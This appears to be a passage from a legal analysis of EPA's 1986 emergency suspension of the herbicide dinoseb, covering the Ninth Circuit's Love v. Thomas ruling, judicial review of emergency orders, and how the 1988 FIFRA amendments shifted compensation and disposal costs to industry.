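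For its emergency finding, EPA estimated that growers would use 10% to 15% of the year's dinoseb during a suspension hearing, between late September and 1 March. They would apply it to crops such as alfalfa, grapes and orchard fruit, and many of these applications involved hand-held sprayers, which can expose workers to high doses. EPA also worried that if sales continued, growers would stockpile dinoseb, making a later ban harder to enforce.

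In 1986, EPA concluded that the risks of using dinoseb during the hearing would probably outweigh the benefits, and it called that an emergency. In the DCPA order, by contrast, EPA (2024) found a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the hearing.

### Two weeks for nearly a hundred crops

Around 1 August, EPA had asked its Benefits and Use Division to estimate by 1 September what growers would lose. Kozinski reconstructed the work from EPA documents and the testimony of Roger Holtorf, the economist who led the team. The staff were already busy with other projects and had about two weeks to assess nearly a hundred crops.

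The staff identified about 15 crops to study, starting with those on which the most dinoseb was used. Green peas and snap beans came sixth and seventh, each with about 2% of national use. By then, Holtorf testified, "we flat ran out of resources". The staff never reached caneberries, such as raspberries and blackberries, or cucurbits, such as cucumbers and squash.

EPA's decision-makers relied on a summary dated August 1986, a less detailed version of a May document whose authors had warned that it "should not be considered as a benefit analysis". The staff said they had not used outside sources because of the "sensitive nature of suspension proceedings", but did not explain what made the proceedings sensitive. EPA did telephone some people in the Northwest, but nobody recorded what they said. The summary listed paraquat as a substitute for dinoseb on caneberries, although paraquat was not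 registered for that use.

EPA's figures for peanuts show what was missing for the smaller crops:

| Crop | Share of dinoseb use | Estimated cost to growers per year | What the estimate covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | 9% | $71 million | A 20% fall in yield and more expensive weedkillers |
| Green peas | 2% | $1.2 million | More expensive weedkillers |
| Snap beans | 2% | $477,000 | More expensive weedkillers |
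| Berries | 0.5% | $78,000 | More expensive weedkillers |
| Cucurbits | Little or none | No figure | EPA inferred a small benefit from the small use |

Almost all of the peanut estimate came from lost yield, which EPA did not estimate for the other crops. EPA was also inconsistent about berries, writing in the emergency order that the cost could exceed $78,000 and in the cancellation notice issued the same day that the cost probably would not exceed that amount.

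Ranking crops by the amount of dinoseb used made sense for estimating the national cost, but it was a poor guide to how much any one group of growers depended on the product. It was also a poor guide to risk, because cane and bush berries took about 0.5% of the dinoseb but accounted for about a tenth of the people who applied it (4,600 of roughly 45,000).

### What the growers stood to lose

Pea growers in the Northwest had a problem with black nightshade, a weed with poisonous berries about the size of a pea. Processors would reject a harvest that contained the berries. Dinoseb was the only product that controlled the weed well, and EPA itself had written in the cancellation notice that most alternatives controlled it poorly.

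Raspberry growers used dinoseb to burn back new canes, which increased the crop and let them harvest by machine. The increase was 45% to 90%, by one estimate. The Northwest grew 95% of the country's commercial caneberries, and its growers competed with Canadians who could still use dinoseb. Oregon's lawyer told the appeals court that the case was "about whether we'll be able to have raspberries next year".

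The growers estimated that they could lose $39.2 million in 1987, more than 20 times EPA's national estimate for peas, beans and berries combined. That figure did not include losses to food processors, which were the main employers in several small towns. The growers were seeking an exemption, so their estimate deserves some caution, but EPA had no comparable figure and did not rebut the experts who testified that no other spray would work in the region.

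After the order, four registrants asked for an expedited hearing, but they withdrew ten days after it opened. The growers petitioned EPA to change the order and then sued on 3 April 1987, just as the spraying season was starting. Judge Redden of the federal district court in Oregon heard the case over two days and on 15 April let the growers use dinoseb under strict conditions.

### The court's reasoning

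EPA appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In January 1988 the court agreed with Redden that the order was arbitrary and capricious, but it set aside his conditions. Two of the three judges joined the decision. The third thought the courts had no power to review the order.

Kozinski, writing for the majority, reasoned that EPA had to consider what growers would lose before suspending dinoseb, because whether a pesticide poses an imminent hazard depends on its benefits as well as its risks. He also cited the five factors from the 2,4,5-T case, which include the benefits of continued use.

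EPA argued that it had considered the benefits nationally and that this was enough for a national order. Growers used dinoseb on only about a third of the country's green pea acreage and a fifth of its snap bean acreage, and EPA assumed that costs in the Northwest would resemble those in states such as Wisconsin. Kozinski replied that EPA already knew the region was unusual, because its own documents mentioned the nightshade problem. EPA could have suspended dinoseb crop by crop or area by area. He accepted that EPA could ignore some trivial uses, such as the small citrus use in the aldrin case, but he did not consider a possible loss of $39 million trivial.

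A real emergency might have excused these gaps. But Redden had found that EPA's main reason for haste was the potato crop, and growers had already sprayed it by the time EPA published the order on 14 October. Growers in the Northwest would not spray the crops in the lawsuit until March or April. Kozinski described EPA's approach as "suspending first and asking questions later". EPA could have finished its study or held a suspension hearing over the winter, but it did neither.

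Kozinski limited the ruling. Where "human health is imminently threatened", EPA might still act before studying the economy of every affected region. But here EPA had received information about a possibly disastrous effect on one region, failed to evaluate it, and then let the winter pass. He also acknowledged that the danger to workers might justify the ban even if the losses were as large as the growers feared.

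Parts of this reasoning are open to question. The court gave little attention to autumn and winter spraying on crops other than potatoes, which EPA had listed as a reason for the emergency. It also criticised EPA for what the agency failed to do after issuing the order, although the question was whether the order was arbitrary at the time.

The opinion also treats two separate problems as one. The missing cost figures mattered to the finding of imminent hazard, which covered the 18 months EPA expected cancellation to take, but they had little bearing on the emergency finding. The growers in the lawsuit would spray almost no dinoseb during the four months of a hearing, so they would gain almost nothing from it and expose almost no one to it. Its use on their crops was therefore not an emergency, even if EPA's cost estimates were right.

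### Was the risk the same on every crop?

EPA answered that workers faced the same danger whatever crop they sprayed. It also argued that a detailed study of smaller uses belonged in the cancellation hearing, as Leventhal had suggested in the aldrin case.

The argument about equal risk helps EPA less than it seems to. If the risk is the same on every crop, only the benefits can distinguish one crop from another, so measuring them matters more. EPA's own estimates also showed large differences in exposure, although every job fell short of the safety margin the agency wanted.

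EPA had undermined its own argument before the growers sued. On 30 March 1987, after a hearing, it allowed growers in Washington and Idaho to use dinoseb again on dry peas, lentils and chickpeas. Redden saw no reasonable explanation for treating green peas differently, since the same people often sprayed both and faced the same risks. The Justice Department later said that the dry pea growers had given EPA materially different evidence. That may explain the different treatment, but it also shows that better information about benefits could change the result.

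To protect workers on those crops, EPA barred women under 45 from applying dinoseb, a kind of restriction it had called impractical the previous October. *Frightening Tale of Dinoseb Is Rule, Not Exception*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, objected that women could still enter treated fields and that the rule ignored the risk of sterility in men. EPA had raised both objections itself when it first rejected such restrictions.

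In its 1989 Supreme Court brief, the Justice Department wrote that the Ninth Circuit was wrong to overturn the order on its merits. It gave no reasons, because the farmworkers asking the Court to take the case contested only the growers' right to sue.

The Department's view is plausible. EPA had expected peanut growers to lose $71 million in the first year and suspended dinoseb anyway. Another $39 million in expected losses would probably not have led EPA to leave the chemical on sale nationwide, but it might have led the agency to exempt a few crops, as it did for dry peas.

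In 1979, Harvey upheld the ban on 2,4,5-T despite serious doubts about the study behind it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the dinoseb order even though Redden had found the evidence of danger sound. Both courts applied arbitrary and capricious review, under which an agency may rely on weak evidence about a relevant factor but may not leave the factor out. A rough but honest estimate of the damage to Northwest crops might have saved the order. Crowell & Moring still used the dinoseb case in 2024 to explain how courts review emergency suspensions.

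### The 1979 and 1986 calendars

EPA assumed hearings of about the same length in both cases, but the spraying seasons fell differently:

| | 2,4,5-T | Dinoseb |
|---|---|---|
| New study or studies reach EPA | Late January or early February 1979 | Late June 1986 |
| Emergency order | 28 February | 7 October |
| Expected length of hearing | 3½ to 4 months | 4 months |
| Expected end of hearing | Mid to late June | Early February 1987 |
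| Main spraying season | March to May | Potato vines: mostly over by about 1 October. Northwest crops in the lawsuit: from March or April |
| Spraying an ordinary suspension would have missed | Most of the season | Autumn and winter uses, 10% to 15% of the year's total |

A hearing in 1986, unlike one in 1979, could have ended before the growers who later sued started spraying. EPA had set strict deadlines totaling 122 days for the dinoseb hearing: 15 days from the first conference to the start of evidence, 90 to hear the evidence, and 17 for the recommendation and final decision. The hearing opened on 20 October, so if the registrants had not withdrawn, EPA should have had a decision by about 19 February. EPA had written in the emergency order that its deadlines should allow a decision before the spring growing season.

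EPA could therefore have used an ordinary suspension for peas, beans, berries and cucurbits without exposing more workers on those crops in the meantime. The growers could also have applied to take part in the hearing and presented their evidence about nightshade. An emergency order still made sense for crops that growers sprayed in winter. EPA had combined two procedures this way for ethylene dibromide in 1983.

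EPA would have had a stronger case for an emergency if it had acted sooner. Four months starting in early July would have covered most of the season for killing potato vines, one of dinoseb's largest uses. By the time EPA acted in October, most of that exposure had already happened, even though the agency had given its economists only two weeks.

### The settlement

Only six registrants had contested cancellation, for 37 of the roughly 300 registrations, and the rest had already ended automatically. In March 1988, two months after the growers' victory in the Ninth Circuit, the last two registrants, Cedar and Drexel, settled with EPA. According to *Northwest Food Processors Ass'n v. Reilly*, the settlement cancelled the remaining registrations, allowed limited use of existing stocks and compensated certain holders of dinoseb. EPA approved it on 10 June 1988. As with 2,4,5-T, the registrations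 ended without a full hearing on the risks and benefits.

Growers challenged the cancellation, and farmworkers challenged the permission to use some of the remaining stock on certain Northwest crops. In March 1989 the Ninth Circuit upheld EPA's order in full. In its opinion that September, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, the court held that users without a registration could not block a settlement between EPA and the remaining registrants. Although the growers had shown that EPA must consider their losses before an emergency suspension, they could not make a manufacturer keep its registration.

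## Who can challenge an emergency order and what a court can do

The growers who won the dinoseb case held no pesticide registrations, so they could not request the expedited hearing that FIFRA provides after an emergency order. The manufacturers could, but they dropped their requests within weeks. The courts therefore had to decide whether the growers could sue.

There are three ways to contest an emergency suspension:

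| Route | Who can start it | Question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited hearing | A registrant, within five days of notice | Is there an imminent hazard? | EPA confirms, changes or lifts the ban |
| Federal district court | A registrant, or someone else with a registrant's consent | Was the order arbitrary, or did EPA break its procedures? | The court stays the order or leaves it in force |
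| Petition under EPA's "Subpart D" rules | Anyone the order harms | Does new evidence justify changing the suspension? | EPA changes the ban for those users |

Users who file written arguments in an expedited hearing can appeal the result, but only if the hearing reaches one. EPA published the dinoseb order on 14 October 1986 and the registrants withdrew on 30 October, so a grower who learned of the order from the Federal Register had 16 days to file. In *Nagel v. Thomas*, a federal district court ruling from western Michigan, Enslen (1987) noted that gladiolus growers there apparently did not know about the hearing until November.

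A registrant that has given up its own hearing can still let users sue. Cedar Chemical, one of the four companies that withdrew, consented to the Northwest growers' lawsuit. Consenting costs a company little compared with a hearing, which requires paying lawyers and expert witnesses.

### Dry peas and green peas

Subpart D comes from EPA's regulations, not from FIFRA. A petitioner needs substantial new evidence that might materially affect the suspension and that nobody could have found earlier with due diligence. If the petition passes that test, EPA holds a hearing on whether to change the ban for those users. The ban ordinarily stays in force in the meantime.

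Growers of dry peas, lentils and chickpeas in Washington and Idaho used this route successfully. Their association petitioned on 20 January 1987, and EPA granted a hearing three weeks later. The hearing ended on 10 March, the judge recommended changing the order, and EPA agreed on 30 March, 69 days after the petition. On 3 April EPA also granted a hearing for the same crops in Oregon.

The Northwest Food Processors Association petitioned for green peas, snap beans, caneberries and cucurbits on 11 February, according to the trial opinion that Kozinski later reviewed. On 1 April EPA refused to hold a hearing on the peas and beans because it saw no substantial new evidence that might change its decision. It had not responded about the caneberries and cucurbits when the trial court ruled two weeks later.

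Yet much of the evidence that helped the growers in court came from this petition or from EPA's review of other crops. EPA asked whether the evidence might change the outcome, while the court asked whether EPA had considered what growers would lose.

The due diligence requirement also fits emergency orders poorly. Growers had no notice of the dinoseb order, so they had no particular reason to collect evidence against it beforehand. EPA's economists had avoided outside sources.

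The growers could have asked a court to review EPA's refusal. Instead, two days after the refusal, they challenged the original October order, which raised a harder question about the court's power.

### Can a court review a ban after the registrants give up?

Two paragraphs of section 6(c) appear to conflict on whether a court can review an emergency suspension order. Under paragraph (2), which paragraph (3) applies to emergency orders, the suspension takes effect and "shall not be reviewable by a court" if no registrant asks for a hearing within five days. But paragraph (4) allows "immediate review" in a district court of any suspension order "entered prior to a hearing". The dinoseb order seemed to fit both rules, because EPA issued it before a hearing and the registrants then gave up the hearing.

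Judge Redden thought the answer was simple. The registrants had asked for a hearing, so the bar in paragraph (2) did not apply. Kozinski rejected that reasoning on appeal, since a company that withdraws its request has given up the hearing just as fully as one that never asks. He reached the same result by another route:

- Paragraph (4) must cover some orders. Paragraph (2) bars review of ordinary suspensions that nobody contests, which leaves emergency suspensions.
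- EPA accepted this but said review was available only while a hearing was still possible. After that, the emergency order became a final one automatically. Kozinski found nothing in FIFRA that created such a final order, and EPA had not issued one.
- The bar in paragraph (2) refers to the notice EPA sends before an ordinary suspension. In an emergency, the ban is already in force when the registrant receives notice.
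- Paragraph (4) lets a court stay an order until EPA decides on cancellation. An earlier Senate bill would have ended the stay at the suspension hearing, so Congress seems to have expected court review to matter for longer.

Kozinski admitted that the issue was "far from clear-cut" and that EPA's position was "not implausible". He relied partly on the general presumption that courts can review what agencies do.

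Judge Norris, dissenting, called this a "tortured and hypertechnical reading of the statute". He argued that if no registrant wants a hearing, an ordinary suspension differs from an emergency one only in taking effect five days later. He saw no reason for Congress to let users sue in one case but not the other.

Enslen had already ruled against the Michigan gladiolus growers in May 1987, six weeks after Redden's decision in *Love v. Thomas*. The growers relied heavily on *Love*, but Enslen declined to follow it. He borrowed Judge Harvey's comparison between an emergency suspension and a temporary restraining order. He reasoned that registrants who abandon their hearing have in effect agreed to the longer ban, so it made no sense to let someone else challenge the shorter emergency one. He also thought that a lawsuit six months after the order was not "immediate" review.

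Enslen's second reason for dismissing the case was that the growers had not petitioned EPA under Subpart D. He thought a petition could have worked because the only growers he knew to have filed one had succeeded. But EPA had denied the green pea and snap bean growers' petition eight weeks earlier.

In its 1989 Supreme Court brief, the Justice Department sided with Norris and Enslen, arguing that the words "prior to a hearing" imply that a hearing will follow. But it explained the longer stay differently, as a compromise between the two Senate committees. The committees apparently wanted to avoid a new lawsuit over each suspension decision while cancellation was pending.

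The government's best argument is about timing. EPA had expected the suspension hearing to take four months, and the growers sued almost six months after the order. By then the period covered by the emergency finding had passed, and the practical question was whether the ban should last until cancellation. Congress had left it to registrants to contest that.

The best argument for Kozinski's reading is that only a court can test the emergency finding. The expedited hearing does not consider that finding, and on the government's reading registrants could end court review within days by giving up the hearing. A grower who sued promptly could then lose the case because a manufacturer gave up its hearing. Norris's comparison also leaves out the additional finding EPA must make before acting without notice.

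The Justice Department thought the ruling was wrong but advised the Supreme Court not to take the case. No other appeals court had decided the question, and the Department considered it speculative that more lawsuits would deter EPA. The Court declined to hear the case. Kozinski's reading therefore binds federal trial courts in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, while courts elsewhere remain free to follow Enslen.

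### When the manufacturer wants to stop

Even a successful lawsuit may not help users for long if nobody wants to keep the registration. In *McGill v. EPA*, decided in April 1979, users of the insecticide Mirex wanted to finish a cancellation hearing that had run for three years and filled more than 13,000 pages, but the only registrant, a Mississippi state body for controlling fire ants, had agreed to give up its registrations.

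Congress let users request cancellation hearings because Edwin Crosby of the National Canners Association had pointed out that a manufacturer might defend a product's main uses but abandon a minor one that mattered greatly to some growers. This had happened with DDT. According to the opinion reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, nobody had addressed what should happen when the sole registrant gives up every use.

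Judge Rubin openly tried to guess how Congress would have voted. He decided that it would not have let any user force the government through a long, expensive hearing after the registrant had settled. Users could apply for a registration themselves, even if they could not make the chemical, and use the old transcripts as evidence, but they would still need a manufacturer.

The Northwest growers met the same obstacle in 1988. In their settlements with EPA, Cedar and Drexel promised not to help anyone else keep dinoseb registered. The American Frozen Food Institute, which represented processors, asked for a full public cancellation hearing, but EPA refused and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal.

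The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in June 1990, argued that such a hearing would be pointless. A registration permits a company to sell a pesticide but does not require it to, so a victory for the users would not put dinoseb back on the market. This argument is convincing for new production but less so for existing stocks, because the settlements already let growers use some of these under restrictions and a hearing might have let them use more.

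### What evidence a judge may hear

A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the agency's file. An emergency order comes before any hearing, so the file contains no testimony, and people outside the agency may not have had a chance to add to it.

EPA nevertheless asked Judge Harvey to cancel his hearing on 2,4,5-T and rely on the agency's file. He refused and heard witnesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. He also let Dow and the other plaintiffs obtain EPA documents and question lower-level officials and contractors under oath, but only to establish what the file contained.

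Kozinski later explained that outside evidence was appropriate because Congress had sent emergency orders to the district courts, which can hear witnesses. Suspension orders issued after a hearing go instead to the appeals courts, which work from a written record. The Senate Commerce Committee had said the two were treated differently because emergency orders have no hearing record.

A judge can use the extra evidence to find out what EPA considered and whether it missed something important, but not to decide whether the ban was wise. Redden heard from Holtorf, the EPA economist, and from James Lamb, an assistant to the head of EPA's pesticide programme. He also accepted evidence, some of it produced after the order, that other sprays did not work well in the Northwest. Kozinski allowed this because Redden had used it only to see whether EPA had considered the growers' losses at all.

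That distinction is hard to maintain. Testimony that growers have no substitute shows what EPA left out, but it also suggests that EPA reached the wrong answer. The Justice Department pointed out that much of the evidence Redden relied on did not exist when EPA issued the order. But if judges could look only at EPA's file, the agency could make its order harder to challenge by collecting less information.

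### Twelve conditions on dinoseb

Redden ruled for the growers 12 days after they sued, but he did not simply lift the ban. He let them use dinoseb on four kinds of crop in Oregon, Washington and Idaho, under 12 conditions modelled on those EPA had set for dry peas:

- **Sales:** dealers could sell only to growers of these crops, only as much as their acreage required, and had to keep records.
- **Workers:** only certified applicators could use dinoseb, and women under 45 could not mix, load or apply it. A new label had to warn of the risks to pregnancy, male fertility and general health.
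- **Equipment:** growers could not spray from aircraft. They had to use closed systems for mixing and loading, a specified tractor system for spraying, and protective coveralls and gloves.
- **Amount:** the limit ranged from 2.5 pounds an acre for caneberries to 4.5 for snap beans and cucurbits. Nobody could spray more than 80 acres a day.
- **Weather and drift:** spraying of peas, beans and cucurbits had to stop if the wind exceeded ten miles an hour, and tractors needed closed, pressurised cabs. Caneberry growers could use open tractors if drivers wore protective clothing, but had to prevent all drift.

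An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) complained that EPA's exception for dry peas had "ended up swallowing the rule".

Kozinski thought Redden's order was carefully drafted and would normally have been "entirely appropriate". But under FIFRA, a court's order can "only" stay the suspension until EPA decides on cancellation. Redden could stay the ban or leave it in force, but he could not write a different one, because Congress had left that to EPA.

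The appeals court could not tell whether Redden would have allowed dinoseb without his safeguards, so it sent the case back for him to decide whether to grant a stay. It did not rule on an argument by farmworkers' unions that the restriction on women violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Limiting judges this way makes sense because they hear only a few days of evidence and have no staff to check whether a certain glove or tractor cab protects workers. But Redden had mostly adapted EPA's own conditions, and the limit left him with two worse choices. He could stay the order, which would lift the ban without imposing his safeguards, or refuse a stay and leave growers under an order he had found unlawful.

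EPA could still offer a compromise. Kozinski noted that the agency could change its order, as it had for dry peas, or start an ordinary suspension hearing in which the growers could take part. Redden could then consider any new restrictions when deciding on a stay, but a good result would depend on the agency that had just lost the case.

### Did the promised hearing ever reach a decision?

None of the six emergency suspensions is known to have led to a decision after an expedited hearing. The two 1979 orders, on 2,4,5-T and silvex, share the first row:

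| Order | Did registrants ask for a hearing? | What happened | Reason for giving up or not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,4,5-T and silvex, 1979 | Yes | It opened that spring, but the registrants withdrew | Unclear. A decision would have come after most of the spraying season |
| Ethylene dibromide in soil, 1983 | No request known | No hearing known | Unclear. Pesticides were a small part of the market for the chemical |
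| Ethylene dibromide on grain and in milling, 1984 | No request known | No hearing known | Unclear. Most millers had already stopped using it |
| Dinoseb, 1986 | Yes, four companies | It opened on 20 October, and all four withdrew on 30 October | "Not apparent from the record", according to Kozinski |
| DCPA, 2024 | No request known | No hearing known | AMVAC chose to give up its registrations |

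One of the dinoseb companies, A.H. Marks, filed its request on 27 October and withdrew three days later. In the DCPA case, AMVAC announced in late August 2024, within weeks of the order, that it would voluntarily cancel its registrations, according to TurfNet's *Emergency use suspension leads to cancellation of 60 plus year old herbicide*.

Both ordinary suspensions in the 1970s, by contrast, went through a full expedited hearing to a decision. The most likely explanation is that Shell and Velsicol could keep selling during those hearings. After an emergency order, a registrant has to pay for a hearing while its product is off the market, and it bears the burden of persuasion. Even if it wins, it faces a cancellation case on much of the same evidence. Waiting for that case, or settling it, may be cheaper.

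Registrants may instead have given up because EPA was right and they expected to lose. We can't tell from the record which explanation is correct, especially with so few cases. Dow, at least, went on to spend heavily fighting the 2,4,5-T cancellation case, so it had not accepted EPA's evidence when the suspension hearing ended.

No order under FIFRA's emergency power has yet been confirmed or corrected on the evidence at a later hearing. This weakens an important argument for letting EPA act first, which is that its orders can be contested afterwards. The Supreme Court relied on the owner's chance to contest the action later in the food seizure cases, and the Seventh Circuit likewise told Nor-Am in 1970 to wait for its hearing on mercury fungicides.

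Courts ruled on emergency bans in 1979 and 1987, but Judge Harvey asked only whether EPA had made a clear error, and Judge Redden did not question the science. The only hearing known to have changed an emergency ban was the dry pea growers' hearing under Subpart D, a procedure that Congress did not write into FIFRA.

Registrants' interests also differ from those of the people a mistaken ban may hurt most. The Northwest growers used only a small share of the country's dinoseb, so manufacturers had little reason to pay for a hearing on those growers' crops alone. The growers, who feared heavy losses, had no right to request one.

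## Who paid for the bans, and why no order came between 1986 and 2024

The Northwest growers could not claim compensation from the government for their lost harvests. But section 15 of FIFRA required the government to reimburse anyone who owned dinoseb when EPA banned it, including its manufacturers, for the cost of the product. Section 19 required EPA to collect and dispose of the chemical if the owner asked. After the bans on 2,4,5-T, silvex, ethylene dibromide (EDB) and dinoseb, the expected bill was several times the annual budget of EPA's pesticide programme.

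Congress moved most of that cost to industry in 1988. Emergency orders became much cheaper for the government, yet EPA did not issue another until 2024.

### What the government owed

Congress added section 15 in the same 1972 law that split the suspension power. Ferguson, a lawyer for the pesticide manufacturers' association, and Gray, a lawyer at EPA, write in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (1989) that Congress wanted to protect people left holding a product that EPA had to ban quickly. Stocks of farm chemicals can be very large just before a growing season.

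Under section 15, an owner could claim compensation only if EPA had both suspended and cancelled the registration. Acting early through an ordinary or emergency suspension could therefore cost the government money, while cancellation alone did not.

EPA could reduce the bill by letting people use up their stock. Ferguson and Gray wrote that it often allowed this because it assumed that limited use across the country did less environmental harm than collecting the whole stock for disposal. Environmentalists questioned calling a pesticide an imminent hazard and then letting people finish it.

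Section 15 also gave registrants a reason to stop contesting cancellation. A company that won its case could sell its product again but got no compensation, while one that gave up its registration after a suspension could, in effect, sell its leftover stock to the government.

Chevron seems to have done this with silvex. In July 1981, while the main case over 2,4,5-T and silvex was in settlement talks, the U.S. Court of Claims awarded Chevron $12,880,842.98 for itself and the dealers who had bought its products, in *A.M. Lewis, Inc. v. United States* (1981). The online text of the ruling calls the chemical "Silver", evidently an error for silvex, since the suspension date matches.

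Cedar Chemical had more trouble getting paid for dinoseb. Its lawyer said it had settled because, by the end of 1987, dinoseb had been off the market for a year, and a cancellation case would have taken at least two more years and cost too much. Judge Rader quoted this argument in *Cedar Chemical Corp. v. United States*, a 1989 Claims Court ruling. It explains why Cedar gave up the cancellation case, but not why it had abandoned the suspension hearing after ten days.

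Rader dated Cedar's agreement with EPA to 31 December 1987, a month before the growers won in the Ninth Circuit rather than two months after. EPA agreed that Cedar was entitled to compensation and promised to take its stock within a year. Cedar had consented to the growers' first lawsuit. The growers then brought a second one challenging the cancellation, and the Attorney General could not approve payment until it was over. Rader refused to order earlier payment and awarded no interest.

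### A bill larger than the budget

The figures that Congress had in 1988 were mostly claims and estimates:

| Substance | Compensation | Stock for disposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,4,5-T and silvex | More than $30 million claimed, including claims for EDB | About 1.4 million pounds of granules and 35,000 gallons of liquid, mostly gone by 1989 |
| EDB | Included above | Still in storage because EPA had no safe way to destroy it |
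| Dinoseb | About $40 million expected | Three to five million gallons, which EPA was still collecting |

A House committee estimated that disposing of all these chemicals would cost more than $195 million. That was over three times the pesticide programme's annual operating budget of about $60 million, and nearly three times the compensation.

Disposal also threatened EPA's work more directly than compensation did. Ferguson and Gray reported that most of the earlier compensation claims were eventually paid from outside the agency's operating budget. According to a 1984 case that Rader cited, EPA had told one company that it had no funds for such claims and would hold them until that changed. Another company had to sue to get its money.

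Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma complained in 1987 that paying for EDB disposal was "irrevocably compromising EPA's initiatives to identify and accelerate the suspension" of other unsafe pesticides. He also asked why taxpayers should compensate the makers of a hazardous product when no other industry received such compensation.

Kika de la Garza, a congressman from Texas, defended the payments as an environmental measure. According to The Texas Observer (1997), he argued that if the government bought up banned pesticides, farmers would not dump them in the nearest creek. His argument had some merit, since owners had no duty to tell EPA what they held, and the agency used compensation claims to find old stock. But it justified paying farmers and dealers better than it justified paying the manufacturer, which could have taken the product back itself.

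### Congress moves the cost to industry

In December 1987 Congress stopped EPA from using its own budget for compensation. The money would come instead from the Judgment Fund, which the Treasury uses to pay claims against the government. The permanent changes followed in Congress' *Public Law 100-532* (1988), which President Reagan signed on 25 October:

| Cost | Before 1988 | Under the amendments |
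|---|---|---|
| Stock held by farmers and other end users | The government paid | The government still pays, from the Judgment Fund |
| Stock held by dealers | The government paid | The seller refunds them, unless it warned them in writing at the time of sale that it would not. The government steps in if a seller that gave no warning is insolvent |
| Stock held by registrants | The government paid | The government pays only if Congress votes money for that purpose |
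| Disposal | EPA took the stock on request and paid | Mostly industry. The government refunds part of a registrant's storage costs after a recall |

The amendments also let EPA order recalls, and they required companies and commercial applicators to report the banned stock they held (EPA, *FIFRA Amendments of 1988*, 1988).

The U.S. Code's *Indemnities* section still requires both a suspension and a cancellation for payment, and caps the payment at the product's cost or its market value, whichever is lower. It does not compensate growers for lost crops. After the DCPA ban in 2024, AMVAC refunded distributors, retailers and farmers for unopened stock. EPA then invited farmers to claim any remaining loss on the product itself, but excluded transport costs and damage to crops.

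### Was the power too expensive?

Cost is a plausible reason EPA held back after dinoseb, and members of Congress said so at the time. A House committee titled its 1987 report *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*. According to Ferguson and Gray, some supporters of the 1988 amendments wanted to ensure that the prospect of paying compensation would not discourage EPA from regulating aggressively.

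These documents show that critics feared EPA would leave pesticides on sale because it could not afford to suspend them, but they do not identify a case in which it did. EPA suspended dinoseb in 1986 even though it was still storing EDB from the previous ban.

Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. The new compensation rules took effect in April 1989, 180 days after Reagan signed the law, so the old rules applied for only about two and a half years of the nearly 38-year gap. If cost had been the main obstacle, we would expect EPA to have issued more orders in the 1990s.

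### The unions' warning

The dinoseb ruling, *Love v. Thomas*, allowed users to challenge an emergency order after the registrants had given up their hearing. Farmworkers and their unions told the Supreme Court that the ruling's effect would be "to inhibit the Agency from using its emergency powers at all". They also warned that the Court might never get another chance to correct the ruling, because there would be no more cases if the agency stopped issuing emergency orders.

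The Justice Department replied in 1989 that this was speculative and overstated, but acknowledged that EPA might take the ruling into account. For example, EPA might prefer to argue difficult science in one suspension hearing rather than in several district courts, or worry about enforcing a ban while lawsuits left the ban's future uncertain. The Department thought a chilling effect "may not be implausible" in some cases, but expected it to depend on the crops, the region and the time of year.

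This is useful evidence because the Department was speaking for EPA. But it was a prediction made within three years of the dinoseb order, and both sides had reasons to slant it, since the unions wanted the Court to take the case and the Department did not. EPA is not known to have said later that it dropped an emergency order because of *Love*.

The ruling also left EPA largely free to issue emergency orders. It bound trial courts only in the western states, and EPA could greatly reduce its risk of defeat in court by estimating growers' losses before it acted. Crowell & Moring noted that the DCPA order roughly compared health risks with economic benefits and discussed each factor that the courts had listed. *Love* probably made emergency orders slower to prepare, but that alone can hardly explain why EPA issued none for 38 years.

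### Withdrawal before an order

A registrant that expects to lose its product may prefer to negotiate the terms. AMVAC did this in 1994 with mevinphos, an insecticide used mainly on lettuce and cabbage-family vegetables. EPA linked mevinphos to more than 600 farmworker poisonings over a decade and to five deaths, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Control of Farm Chemicals Needs Overhaul*. AMVAC's president disputed the data and said that nobody had ever died from it. The company offered sealed handling equipment and blood tests for workers, but EPA did not think this was enough, and talks in June 1994 failed. According to EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Mevinphos* (1994), the agency was ready to issue a notice of intent to suspend every registration on 30 June when AMVAC, the only US registrant, asked to cancel them all voluntarily. EPA agreed the next day. AMVAC's lawyer called the cancellation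 an "economic decision".

The terms explain why both sides might have wanted a deal. AMVAC's stock could stay on sale until the end of 1994, and growers could use it until 28 February 1995, according to EPA's *Notice of Receipt of Request for Cancellation, Announcement of Cancellation Order* (1994). AMVAC had to stop production for the US market at once and pay for a recall of what dealers had left. EPA later amended the order in *Mevinphos; Amendment to Cancellation Order and FIFRA Section 6(g) Notification* (1995).

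In exchange, EPA got a permanent ban without a hearing. Formal cancellation hearings had taken more than 1,000 days on average, according to *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. That is almost twice the 18 months EPA had assumed for dinoseb.

The deal served farmworkers less well. EPA had concluded that mevinphos was unsafe for any use, yet the deal's original terms allowed eight more months of spraying. Even a contested suspension might have ended the spraying in about four months.

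As it had with mevinphos, EPA struck a bargain with the main manufacturers of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. They signed an agreement with the agency in June 2000, and in return EPA said it had no current intention of starting cancellation or suspension proceedings over the issues the agreement covered, according to its *Pesticide registration, cancellation, etc*.

Still, two agreements are too few to show how many emergency orders EPA avoided this way, and mevinphos may not count as an avoided order, because a "notice of intent to suspend" begins an ordinary suspension. The published record does not say why EPA chose that route. It may have done so because the talks had already lasted a year and it could hardly claim that there was no time for a hearing. It may also have had *Love* in mind, since growers in California, Washington and Arizona used mevinphos and the courts cannot review an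 ordinary suspension that no registrant contests.

### Suspension for missing data

EPA could also suspend a pesticide for missing data, without having to prove that it was dangerous. Congress gave it that power in 1978, and EPA kept using it while leaving its emergency power unused.

The 1988 amendments made demands for data systematic. Registrants of older pesticides had three months to say whether they wanted to keep their registrations. Those who did then had to identify missing studies, promise to supply them and pay fees of up to $150,000 for each active ingredient. If a company did not respond, EPA could cancel its registration without a hearing. The programme was due to finish by 1997.

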